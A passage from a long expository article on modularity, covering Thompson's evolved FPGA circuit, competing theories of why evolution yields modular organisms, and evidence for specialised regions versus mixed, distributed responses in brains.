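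To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed as many as he could at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour. This left 32 cells. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit work less well. The effect was usually small, such as a stray pulse or a short delay, but for one cell it was severe. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Even a complete wiring diagram would have omitted these connections, so a score computed from it could not have accounted for them.

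Thompson's evolved circuit had many feedback loops and no modular layout. He found this unsurprising, since nothing in his encoding of the configurations favoured modules. To exploit the silicon as fully, a human designer would need equations describing how every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit interacts. Because this is impractical, designers break a circuit into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat the process at higher levels. The evolutionary search only had to test whether each circuit worked.

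The lack of restrictions made the circuit less robust. It worked perfectly only within the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved. When Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, although another member of the final population performed almost perfectly there and 100 more generations restored a perfect score. In effect, the circuit's interface included the room's temperature and the quirks of the silicon, as well as its one input and one output.

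Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon, but he did not compare the circuit with a conventional one. He also did not test whether groups of cells had separate jobs, and there is little reason to expect this in a circuit with only one overall task. His result suggests only that an artefact can work without being modular if nobody has to understand it to make it. It does not show that blind search avoids modules, and in other experiments evolved networks have become modular when the goals they were selected for kept changing.

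## Why evolution produces modular organisms

Thompson's circuit is a typical product of simulated evolution. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, evolved neural networks, hardware and software can almost never be divided into subsystems, because non-modular designs are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because there are so many ways to connect modules that at least one almost always increases fitness.

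Organisms evolved without a designer, but many of their parts seem easy to separate. *Evolution of Modularity* gives examples from the laboratory. Parts of a protein keep their function when biologists fuse them to a different protein. Bacteria will follow a different chemical if biologists replace their receptor circuit. Changing particular genes can give a fly legs where its antennae should be. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) states that biologists do not agree on why such modularity evolved, and that it probably has several causes.

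### Modules in cells and genomes

In 1999, Leland Hartwell and three colleagues proposed that biologists study the cell as a collection of modules, each with a function separable from those of the others. The ribosome, which builds proteins, is a module whose parts stay together in one place. A signalling pathway is also a module. Its molecules may be scattered through the cell, but they bind to their own partners and little else. So although the definition is based on function, it assumes some separation, either in space or in chemistry.

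Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg (1996) defined modularity by the effects of genes. A genotype–phenotype map shows which traits change when a gene changes, much as Suh's design matrix shows which functions change when a designer alters a parameter. Many genes affect several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. The map is modular if each gene's effects fall mainly within one group of traits that serve a common function, such as the bones and muscles of a beak. A modular map can arise when genes lose their effects on other groups (parcellation) or when they gain effects on related traits that used to vary separately (integration).

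A modular map is useful because most mutations that have any effect do harm. Suppose a mutation has a one-in-ten chance of improving each group of traits it affects, and otherwise damages that group. A mutation that affects only the beak then improves it one time in ten. If it affects the beak and the wings independently, it improves both only one time in a hundred.

Wagner suggested that such a map could evolve when selection favours change in one group of traits and stability in the others. If a bird population needs longer beaks but already has suitable wings, gene variants that affect only the beak have an advantage over those that also alter the wings. This kind of modularity does not require clusters in a wiring diagram. The fly embryo's AC/DC circuits, for example, can change separately without forming such clusters.

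*Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* (Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the evolution of two traits. When every mutation could affect both traits, the trait under stronger selection approached its best value exponentially faster than the other. On a modular map, which reduces pleiotropy, the population settled into a state in which both traits improved at the same rate. This doesn't contradict the beak and wings calculation, but it means that modular organisms won't always improve fastest where selection is strongest.

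### Changing goals

*Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) repeats the standard account that modularity is useful because one part can change without requiring changes throughout the system. This helps only when an organism's descendants need to adapt. Clune and colleagues point out that selection for future adaptability is at best indirect and may be too weak to explain why organisms are as modular as they are.

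Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) proposed that modularity becomes beneficial sooner if the environment keeps changing to present new problems made of the same subproblems, which they called "modularly varying goals". They evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on a "retina" of eight pixels, four wide and two high. Certain patterns on the left half counted as a left object (L), and certain patterns on the right half as a right object (R). Networks evolved with the fixed goal of detecting "L and R" were not modular, but those evolved with a goal that kept switching between "L and R" and "L or R" had two modules, one for each side, and a small final part that combined their outputs. Kashtan and Alon reported the same effect in a separate experiment with logic circuits.

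A simple version of the modular network shows why it can switch so easily. Let one unit have activity *l* = 1 if there is a left object and 0 otherwise, and let another unit do the same for the right side with activity *r*. The output unit can then use these rules:

- "L and R": active if *l* + *r* − 1.5 > 0
- "L or R": active if *l* + *r* − 0.5 > 0

Changing one constant is enough to switch between the goals. If every unit responded to a mixture of both sides, the same switch might require changing almost all the weights. McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery argue that if only one module has to change, and it contains a tenth of the network's weights, evolution has a tenth as many dimensions to search.

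Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, looked for the effect in nature by asking whether bacteria from more variable environments have more modular metabolic networks. Clune and colleagues report that the study found this correlation. It only weakly supports the theory, because variable environments differ from stable ones in many other ways. Network size could also matter, since Tosh, in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?*, notes that the modularity of bacterial metabolic networks increases with their size, mostly between about 50 and 200 nodes.

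The simulated effect may not be general. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* states that it appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network. The paper adds that it is unclear how many natural environments change in a modular way. A warmer climate, for example, may alter an animal's food, predators and diseases at once, leaving few of its old subproblems intact.

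*The variability of evolvability*, published in 2025, adds to these doubts. It describes simulated gene networks that evolved as the environment switched between two fitness landscapes, each of which assigns a fitness to every possible network. Average fitness and robustness to mutation increased consistently, but the amount of adaptability that evolved depended heavily on the pair of landscapes. A result from "L and R" and "L or R" may therefore be weak evidence about other pairs of goals.

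### A replication that mostly failed

McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery tried to repeat the retina experiment in 2022. Their networks had fewer than twenty units and evolved non-modular structures whether the goal was fixed or kept switching. Changing the mutation rate, the population size and the way parents were chosen made no difference.

The researchers who attempted the replication said it had "mostly" failed, rather than failed outright, because they had not attempted the logic circuits and had used a simpler rule than Kashtan and Alon's for choosing parents. They doubted that the rule explained the failure, since a general cause of modularity should not depend on such a detail. The rate of switching may matter more, because other researchers have found the effect only at some rates.

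Their proposed explanation was that repeated switching between the same two goals favours whichever network handles that one switch best. Some non-modular networks may need even fewer changes than a modular network to get from "and" to "or". Selection would then favour these fine-tuned networks, which would have no advantage if a new goal appeared. To prevent fine-tuning, they suggested drawing each new goal from a large set of goals that share the same subproblems, and never using one twice. They also accepted that their method might have been unable to find the modular solutions.

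Fine-tuning could explain why their networks were tangled, but it doesn't explain why Kashtan and Alon's were modular. Clune and colleagues had also obtained modular networks by changing goals in their version of the retina task, but the effect weakened when the goals changed slowly. So changing goals can probably produce modules, but only under conditions that nobody has fully identified. Such a fragile effect is unlikely to be the main cause of modularity throughout nature.

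McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery planned a closer replication, and Kashtan was willing to share the original code. A reader of their work later tried a related test on networks that were trained instead of evolved. The networks had to add two handwritten digits, and in some runs the weight given to each digit in the sum kept changing. When one digit was replaced, activity changed about 20% less in networks trained on the changing sum than in networks trained on the plain sum. The test had only about four runs of each kind and used an improvised measure, so the result is weak evidence at most.

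### The cost of connections

Clune and colleagues tested an explanation that does not require the environment to change. A nerve fibre takes material to build and energy to run, and a long one delays signals. Neuroscientists since Santiago Ramón y Cajal, in the 1890s, had suspected that selection for fewer and shorter connections might produce modules as a side effect, but nobody had tested this in an evolving population.

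The experiment used the same retina task with the fixed goal "L and R". Each population contained 1,000 networks and evolved for 25,000 generations. A network's performance was the percentage of all 256 possible patterns that it classified correctly. In 50 runs, selection depended only on performance. In another 50, it also favoured networks with a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections. The cost affected selection only 25% of the time, to reflect the greater importance of performance.

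The table also includes a second experiment, in which Clune and colleagues took networks that performed perfectly on one goal and measured how long the networks took to perform perfectly on the other. All values are medians except the two percentages of runs.

| | Selection for performance only | Selection for performance and low cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
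| Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with separate units that solved the left and right subproblems perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "L and R" to "L or R" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "L or R" to "L and R" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues investigated why performance alone did not produce modules by searching for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout the range of modularity, so selection for performance did not favour modular ones. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, however, modularity was high. Connections between the two sides are unnecessary until the final step, so removing the earlier ones lowers the connection cost without reducing performance.

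Several checks made other explanations less likely. Replacing the cost with a random number did not increase modularity, so the effect did not come just from selecting for two things at once. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results, as did placing the inputs in random order so that pixels from the same side no longer started out next to each other. Clune and colleagues also made mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them, but this did not reduce the number of connections or produce modules. Another group found that connection costs also produced modularity in evolved computer chip layouts.

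It is less certain that modularity caused the faster adaptation. Networks that evolved under a connection cost also had fewer connections, so there was less to adjust when the goal changed. They may also have been more hierarchical. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that connection costs made evolved networks hierarchical as well as modular, and that hierarchy improved adaptability even after controlling for modularity. Some of the difference between 3 generations and 65 could therefore come from having fewer connections or more hierarchy, which usually accompany modularity.

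Penalising connections also raised Q when the networks had to report whether any four pixels were on, a task that requires information from the whole retina and so has no separate parts. The increase was smaller than in the original task. Even in the original task, the left and right inputs ended up in the same module in 44% of runs. Penalising connections favours structural separation directly, but functional specialisation follows only if the task can be divided and evolution happens to find that division.

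As an explanation of organisms, the theory is strongest for nervous systems and blood vessels, where there is good evidence of selection for short or cheap connections. Clune and colleagues could only suggest what might play the same role in other networks. For example, a gene has limited room nearby for regulatory proteins to bind, and extra steps in a signalling pathway could delay an urgent response. They left these suggestions for others to test. (Wiring costs can also be added to networks trained by gradient descent, the usual way of training artificial networks.)

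### One genome, several patterns of activity

Another explanation is that one set of genes has to serve many kinds of cell. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, simulated gene networks that had to produce a new pattern of activity in some conditions and keep an old one in others. For example, root and leaf cells might need the same activity in one group of genes but different activity in another. A link from the second group to the first could disturb activity that should stay the same. Selection therefore favours networks with few links between the groups.

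This mechanism doesn't need a fluctuating environment, because a single genotype produces both patterns. Under changing goals, a population has to evolve again after each switch. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner think their explanation suits plant and animal bodies better, because the demands on many of their traits stay much the same over time.

A 2018 follow-up, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, compared simulated populations before and after selection for a second pattern. Their average modularity, measured on a rescaled version of Q, rose from −0.16 to 2.46. It rose more in networks with fewer connections.

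The result depends on how the patterns are presented. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes a simulated contest between hosts and parasites in which the target pattern alternated over time. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when the contest involved only half of the genes. Unlike Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's model, this one presented the targets one after the other instead of together, allowed gene activity to take any value instead of just a few, and disturbed the networks through mutations instead of the environment.

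Selection for stable patterns can also produce modules in robot controllers. In *Spontaneous Evolution of Structural Modularity in Robot Neural Network Controllers*, Bongard (2011) evolved controllers made of on–off units and selected those that settled into fixed patterns corresponding to successful behaviour. Their wiring became modular without direct reward for modularity.

### How mutations change connections

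Friedlander and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, argue that simulations often fail to produce modules because they use unrealistic mutations. Most simulations add a random number ε to the strength *w* of a connection. Friedlander and colleagues think that real mutations are more like multiplication:

- Sum rule: *w* → *w* + ε
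- Product rule: *w* → *w*(1 + ε)

If *w* is 0.01 and ε is 0.1, the sum rule gives 0.11, eleven times the original strength, but the product rule only 0.011. Weak connections therefore tend to stay weak under the product rule, and a connection of exactly zero stays at zero. The population gradually shifts toward designs with many weak or missing connections.

This matters when many designs work equally well. The network described at the start, whose two units had the activities *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, could be replaced by one whose units have the activities *a* and *b*. Both networks can supply *a* to one task and *b* to the other, so selection for performance favours neither. But the separated network has more connections of zero, and the product rule makes populations less likely to evolve away from such networks. Friedlander and colleagues found that product-rule mutations, but not sum-rule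 mutations, led to modules when the goal was modular, meaning that particular groups of inputs affected particular groups of outputs.

The product rule can't be the whole explanation, because it never restores a lost connection or creates a new one. Real genomes must also have mutations that add connections, and if these mutations are common enough, they could undo the rule's effect.

### Copying existing parts

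Modules may also arise even if being modular gives no advantage. When a gene is duplicated, the copy usually starts with the same interactions as the original. If this happens repeatedly and the copies later lose different interactions, the network can develop clusters simply because of how it grew.

Tosh compared growth by copying with gradual changes to individual connections. He used networks with 96 inputs, 48 hidden units and one output, which had to respond to 100 randomly chosen patterns and not to another 156. An earlier study had found that networks of this size performed better with a fixed modular layout than with either of two non-modular layouts, while smaller networks did not benefit. Tosh then let evolution change which connections existed as well as their weights. The networks kept about half of their 4,608 possible connections between inputs and hidden units, were no more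 modular than chance, and performed worse than networks with the fixed modular layout. Changing the task, the mutation rates or the starting connections did not help. Gradual evolution seems to have got stuck at mediocre designs because small changes to them could not produce the better modular ones.

Tosh built a modular network by duplication. The process started with one small network of eight inputs and four hidden units, and repeatedly copied everything, including the weights, until there were sixteen modules. Each duplication briefly lowered performance, which then generally rose above its previous level. The drop lasted longer in larger networks, so natural selection might eliminate a new arrangement before it had time to improve.

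Each duplication added new inputs as well as a separate module, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Tosh suggests that some patterns may be easier to tell apart in the new inputs, and that a separate module can process them without interference from the rest of the network. The modules did similar jobs, so the experiment shows how structural separation could evolve without much functional specialisation. In nature, the copies could take on different jobs later.

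Selection may not be responsible for every kind of organisation. Chapel and de Boer (2026), in *Evolutionary Simulations Reveal Role for Genomic Recombination*, found that simulated gene networks reached a similar level of complexity whether or not their genomes recombined, even without selection. They measured complexity, not modularity, but the same comparison with an unselected population would be a good test of any claim that selection made a biological network modular.

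### What selection acts on

*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* divides explanations into those in which modularity is directly advantageous and those in which it is a side effect of evolution. Explanations based on connection costs are hard to place in this scheme, because selection favours less wiring and modules arise along with it. A more useful division here is between explanations in which selection favours separation itself and those in which it favours something that separation makes easier.

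| Explanation | What selection favours | Resulting specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Connection costs | Few or short connections, and so separation directly | Only if the task has separable parts |
| Changing goals | Quick adaptation | A module for each shared subproblem |
| One group of traits must change while others stay the same | Adaptation without side effects | Genes that act mainly on one group of traits |
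| Several patterns of gene activity | Genes that behave differently in different conditions | Groups of genes that can change their activity separately |
| Product-rule mutations | Performance only, while mutation keeps weak connections weak | Only if the goal is modular |
| Duplication | Nothing about the layout, at least at first | Little until the copies diverge |

These causes can reinforce one another. Clune and colleagues found that penalising connections and changing goals together produced more modularity than either did alone. Selection for adaptability cannot favour modular organisms until some are modular enough to adapt faster. Selection for less wiring could produce those first modular organisms, and selection for adaptability could then increase modularity further.

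## Specialised regions and mixed responses in the brain

The best evidence of selection for short connections that use few resources comes from nervous systems, so brains are a good place to look for structural modules. Researchers have also tried harder to match parts to functions in the brain than in any other organ. But neuroscientists find structural modules in maps of connections, and functional ones through scans, stimulation and injuries, so the two kinds of module could easily turn out to be different parts of the brain.

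### Modules in wiring maps

*Network neuroscience and the connectomics revolution* (Betzel, 2020) describes how researchers map the connections of a living human brain. Diffusion MRI measures the directions in which water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so a program can use these directions to reconstruct bundles of fibres. The smallest volume the scanner can distinguish, a voxel, contains about a million neurons. Researchers combine voxels into regions, which become the nodes of a graph, and usually weight each edge by the number of fibre paths the program found between two regions. They then look for modules, often by maximising Q.

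The program misses some real connections and reports others that do not exist. Researchers often discard the weakest connections, and the cut-off they choose affects the results. They can also adjust the search to find a few large modules or many small ones. Some regions are hubs, with far more connections than most. The hubs have many connections to one another and lie in several functional systems, so they are an exception to near-decomposability, much as consumption was in Simon's economy.

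A second kind of map uses "functional connectivity", which is the correlation between the activity of two regions over time. Despite the name, it doesn't measure what the regions do, and their activity may be correlated only because a third region drives both. Yeo, Krienen and colleagues (2011) used scans of 1,000 people at rest to divide the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into seven networks of regions with correlated activity.

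Vázquez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) found that physical connections matched functional connectivity closely in sensory and motor regions, but much less well in association regions, which combine information from many sources.

Betzel suggests that modules develop specialised functions because they are nearly autonomous. Béna and Goodman found in their networks that modular wiring alone doesn't guarantee specialisation, so we need separate evidence of what the brain's regions do.

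### A region for faces

A localiser is a short scan that compares a person's brain activity in two conditions, such as looking at faces and looking at objects. Researchers use it to find the responsive region in each person separately, because the region's exact position varies from person to person and averaging many brains can blur neighbouring regions together. They then test the region under new conditions.

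Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun (1997) used this method to identify the fusiform face area, on the underside of the temporal lobe. In 12 of 15 people, they found a region there that responded more strongly to faces than to common objects. In further tests, it responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands.

Brain scans average over huge numbers of neurons, so a region that responds to faces in a scan could still contain many neurons that don't respond to faces. Doris Tsao and colleagues (2006) tested this by recording from single neurons in one such region in macaque monkeys. Of the neurons that responded to images, 97% were strongly selective for faces.

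Stimulation and injuries show that the region contributes to seeing faces, which selectivity alone doesn't. Josef Parvizi and colleagues (2012) passed a current through electrodes over the face area of a patient awaiting epilepsy surgery. The patient said that the face of the person in front of him had turned into someone else's, while objects changed much less. Damage near this area can leave people unable to recognise faces, whereas another patient, CK, recognised faces normally but had great difficulty recognising objects. Together, these impairments form a double dissociation.

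Both sides of the main dispute agree that the region is specialised, but they describe its function differently. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues (2000) found that it responded more to cars in car experts and more to birds in bird experts. They proposed that its function is to tell apart similar members of familiar categories, of which faces are the most familiar.

Wiring can help to predict where the face area is. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues (2012) used diffusion scans to predict how strongly each voxel in a person's fusiform gyrus would respond to faces, and did so more accurately than by assuming that the person matched the group average. Their method used each voxel's pattern of connections to the rest of the brain, so it doesn't require the face area to be structurally separate, with dense internal connections and few to other regions.

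### A network for language

Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues locate language regions in the brain by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of invented words. These regions are mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011) tested them with arithmetic, music and tasks that required memory or self-control, and found little or no response to most of these.

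Evidence from brain damage supports the distinction. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men with severe aphasia, an impairment of language. The men could not reliably use word order to tell who had done what to whom in a sentence, but they could solve subtractions in which the order of the numbers mattered. Arithmetic therefore doesn't seem to need an intact language network, even when it involves a similar kind of structure.

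Linguists commonly distinguish syntax, the rules for combining words, from the meanings of the words. Fedorenko, Blank and colleagues (2020), in *Lack of selectivity for syntax relative to word meanings throughout the language network*, looked for a region that specialised in syntax, using three types of experiment that earlier researchers had used to argue for one:

- People read sentences with either a grammatical error or a word whose meaning didn't fit.
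- People read pairs of sentences that differed only in their words or only in their structure. A region that processes syntax should respond again when the structure changes.
- People judged whether the sentences in such pairs had the same meaning.

Every region of the network responded to both syntax and word meaning. None responded more to syntax, and some responded more to word meaning.

This doesn't rule out separate groups of neurons, which could be mixed together within each voxel. Tamar Regev and colleagues (2024) looked more closely, using electrodes inside the skulls of patients, and did find groups that behaved differently. The groups differed in how much of the preceding text affected their response, roughly one, four or six words, and were scattered across the network. So the language network has fairly clear functional boundaries on the outside, but its internal divisions may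 not match the ones in a linguistics textbook. (Researchers have also looked for a division between syntax and meaning in language models.)

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and flexible behaviour, have mixed selectivity: they respond to combinations of variables. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from 237 neurons in this region of monkeys' brains. On each trial, a monkey saw two of four objects in sequence. After a delay, it either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or picked out the two objects in the right order. The twelve possible ordered pairs of objects and two tasks gave 24 conditions. Many neurons responded to particular combinations of task and objects in ways that couldn't be explained by adding the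 separate effects of each.

Rigotti and colleagues argue that such neurons are useful because they let other neurons read out many different answers. Suppose that two units have activities *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and that a readout must be active when exactly one of them is on. If the readout can only add a constant to a weighted sum, it needs:

- *w*₁ + *c* > 0 and *w*₂ + *c* > 0, so that it is active when one unit is on
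- *c* < 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* < 0, so that it is inactive when neither or both are on

The two requirements in the first line add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* > 0, and those in the second to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* < 0, so no weights can satisfy both. But if a third unit has activity *ab*, which is 1 only when the first two are both on, the readout can use *a* + *b* − 2*ab* − 0.5.

A unit with the activity *a* + *b* would also have mixed selectivity but wouldn't help, because the readout can already add *a* and *b*. Only nonlinear mixtures, such as *ab*, increase the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of independent directions its patterns span. With 24 conditions, the dimensionality can be at most 24. At that maximum, a readout can divide the conditions into two groups in any of 2²⁴ ways, or about 17 million.

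Rigotti and colleagues estimated that the dimensionality was close to the maximum while the monkeys remembered both objects. It fell sharply on trials where the monkeys made a mistake, although the neurons still carried information about the objects. This fits the idea that the monkeys needed the mixed responses to choose correctly, but the recordings can't show that losing those responses caused the mistakes, because something else, such as a lapse of attention, could have caused both.

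Mixed selectivity is evidence against specialised neurons, but regions or subspaces may still be specialised. The prefrontal cortex as a whole, for example, may have a distinct function even if few of its neurons do. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2025) suggests that mixed selectivity may have causes other than flexible readout. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, argue that groups of specialised neurons form within a region only when its input is low-dimensional.

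### Recordings from across the mouse brain

Researchers mostly record from brain regions they already suspect of doing a particular job. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader survey by the International Brain Laboratory. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task and inserted 699 probes at points on a grid that covered 279 brain areas. The reported total of 621,733 neurons includes signals that may combine several cells. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of these in 201 regions.

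In each trial, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to move it to the centre. The mouse received a drop of water for a correct turn, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one.

| Variable | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the pattern | Single neurons, in the 100 ms after it appeared | 0.5% of neurons were selective |
| Direction of the mouse's choice | Single neurons, in the 100 ms before the wheel moved | 4% of neurons were selective |
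| Reward or noise | Decoding from each region, in the 200 ms after feedback | Successful in nearly all regions |
| Speed of the wheel | Decoding from each region, around the time of movement | Successful in 163 of 201 regions |

The rows with percentages of neurons aren't comparable with the rows about regions, because decoding can pool weak signals from many neurons. The low figure for the side of the pattern is compatible with the 97% that Tsao and colleagues found, because they recorded in a region chosen for its response to faces, whereas the mouse survey sampled the whole brain. Even in the visual cortex, at most about 10% of the mouse neurons were selective, perhaps because many responded to parts of the screen where the pattern never appeared.

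The timing of the visual signals fits the traditional account of specialised stages. They reached the visual part of the thalamus after about 34 ms, the primary visual cortex after about 42 ms, and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after roughly 100 to 120 ms. Activity in many of these midbrain and hindbrain regions also reflected the upcoming choice.

The recordings don't justify Meshulam and colleagues' conclusion that their results rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems supports a given behaviour. Decoding is a form of probing, so it may pick up information that the animal doesn't use. Other experimenters have silenced regions that seemed to be involved in decisions and seen little change in behaviour. The signals after feedback may also come largely from licking up the water. The survey does show that signals related to choice and movement are widespread, so finding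 one in a region is poor evidence that the region specialises in decisions.

Lorenzo Posani and colleagues, in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (2024), used the same data to test whether neurons fall into groups with similar responses. They analysed more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the cortex. Across the whole cortex, they found distinct groups whose arrangement partly matched the anatomical connections between regions. Within single regions, distinct groups were rare and limited to primary sensory areas, so most regions had no clear functional groups that a finer wiring map could match.

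### Neural reuse

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argues that the brain reuses its regions, combining them in different ways for different tasks, which he calls neural reuse. In a 2010 review of 1,469 brain-scan experiments, he sorted the tasks into eleven domains, including vision, language, emotion and mathematics. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of them.

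Some of this overlap may come from combining data from many people and using large regions. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) localised functions separately in each person and found that Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, contains two adjacent parts, one that responds selectively to language and one that responds to many kinds of demanding task. Treating Broca's area as one region would make the same tissue appear to do both.

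Blurring can't explain the reuse of a single neuron. *Allocating structure to function*, which Anderson wrote with Barbara Finlay, gives the example of a smell neuron in *C. elegans* that can direct the worm either towards an odour or away from it, depending on which signalling chemicals are present. Anderson and Finlay also describe the search for a "croak detector" in frogs. A frog's ear has two organs, each tuned to one of the croak's two main frequencies, so biologists looked for a neuron that fired only when both frequencies were present. Anderson and Finlay say that researchers in nearly every such programme came to realise that not every feature of a behaviour had its own neurons or circuits.

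However, findings from the worm are weak evidence about larger brains. The worm has only 302 neurons and can hardly dedicate one to every behaviour, whereas a human brain has billions.

### Pessoa and his critics

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa argues more broadly, in his book *The Entangled Brain* and in Aeon's *How the human brain is like a murmuration of starlings*, that functions emerge from distributed, overlapping networks and are not localised to specific areas. The Brains Blog's *Entangled Brains* (2023) contrasts the brain with a car, which is highly integrated but not entangled in his sense, because its parts have well-defined functions. He thinks we have to study what a brain region does in combination with other regions to find out what it does.

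John Krakauer, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University, defends the modular view in *Modular Brain, Entangled Argument* (2023), a reply to Pessoa. Other critics take positions between Krakauer's and Pessoa's. Wyble (2023), in *In Defense of Modular Thinking*, recommends pluralism. Boone, Van Rooy and De Brigard, in *Not Every Thing Must Go*, accept that cognitive neuroscience needs much revision but have doubts about changes as radical as Pessoa's. For example, they object to his plan to match brain networks with behaviours described in evolutionary terms instead of traditional psychological categories.

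Experiments could settle part of the dispute. When a region is active in many tasks, researchers can test whether it contains one population of neurons that serves them all or several specialised populations close together. Broca's area turned out to contain separate parts, but neurons with mixed selectivity are shared between tasks. Researchers can also test whether an injury impairs one ability and leaves the rest nearly intact. The patients who cannot recognise faces, and the men with aphasia who could still do arithmetic, are strong evidence for Krakauer's side, because they are hard to explain if every ability depends about equally on the same large networks.

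It is also a factual question whether a region processes its inputs in the same way when the task changes. A region could perform the same operation in many tasks, as the adder did in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, or its operation could change, as when a neuropeptide made the crab's LPG neuron join the chewing rhythm. Anderson's 2010 review distinguished a region's "working", the operation it performs, from its "uses", the abilities it contributes to. A brain that reuses its regions can still be modular if each region has one working and many uses. Pessoa's view requires a region's working to depend on the other regions it interacts with.

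The rest of the dispute is about the word "function". Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *The Brain Doesn’t Think the Way You Think It Does* notes that damage to the hippocampus impairs memory, but that memory also needs other networks and the hippocampus contributes to a growing list of other processes. Krakauer and Pessoa could both accept this. The function of the hippocampus is memory if "function" means the ability that suffers most without the region, but if it means everything the region contributes to, the hippocampus has many functions, which change with the task. More recordings could lengthen the list, but they couldn't show which definition to use.

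The face and language regions are selective enough to show that at least some functions have locations in the brain. But they are among the clearest cases of specialisation, and the prefrontal and mouse recordings give little reason to expect that every region is equally specialised, or that specialised regions contain specialised neurons.

### Sharp boundaries from smooth gradients

Even where the brain has distinct functional modules, its wiring may have no corresponding gaps. Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025), in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, show how this could happen with grid cells, neurons that help an animal keep track of its position. A grid cell fires whenever the animal reaches one of many places that form a triangular grid on the floor. The distance between neighbouring places, the cell's period, increases in jumps from one end of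 the entorhinal cortex to the other, so the cells form a few modules with different periods. Yet many properties of the cells and their connections seem to change smoothly along the same axis.

In standard models, each neuron inhibits others a short distance away, and this competition creates a regular pattern of active and inactive patches. If the inhibition distance increases smoothly along the tissue, the spacing of the patches also increases smoothly, so the models do not produce separate modules with distinct spacings. *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* describes the same problem in a model with twelve sheets of neurons. When the sheets were not coupled, the scale of each grid was proportional to its sheet's inhibition distance.

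Khona, Chandra and Fiete added a second local interaction, slightly wider than the first, whose width *d* is the same everywhere. It favours only certain periods, roughly *d* divided by whole numbers. The first interaction favours a broad range of periods that shifts smoothly along the tissue. At each point, the pattern settles on the allowed period that the two interactions together favour most. They call this process peak selection.

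The effect resembles rounding. If the preference rises smoothly from 2.0 to 3.0, the nearest whole number stays at 2 until 2.5 and then jumps to 3. Neurons on either side of the jump have almost identical connections but belong to different modules.

The modules in the simulation worked independently. When the simulated animal moved, the pattern in each module shifted without shifting the patterns in neighbouring modules, and silencing a whole module for 50 ms left the others unaffected. Yet the connections were as continuous across the boundaries as within the modules. Maximising Q could still divide such a strip into clusters, as it can a plain ring of nodes, but with no break in the wiring at the module boundaries, the clusters need not match the modules.

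The model also predicts the ratios between the periods of neighbouring modules. In one animal, the periods of four modules were 98.4, 65.0, 48.4 and 38.8 cm. Multiplying them by 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives about 197, 195, 194 and 194 cm, so the periods are close to a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of the same length. The ratios between neighbouring periods fit the predictions with an *R*² of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. This fit is less impressive than it sounds, because it rests on three ratios from one animal, and Khona and colleagues chose the value of one parameter, the phase, that fitted best. They report a good match in other animals. Averaged over modules and phases, the model predicts a ratio of 1.37, compared with about 1.42 observed across animals.

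The number of modules didn't depend on the size of the tissue or the exact shape of the gradient. But when the second interaction was narrower than the first, rather than wider, the period followed a sawtooth instead of a series of steps. *Bifurcation in space* (Wang, Jiang and Pereira-Obilinovic, 2023) proposes another mechanism by which a cortex built from repeats of one local circuit could develop functional modules, in this case for working memory.

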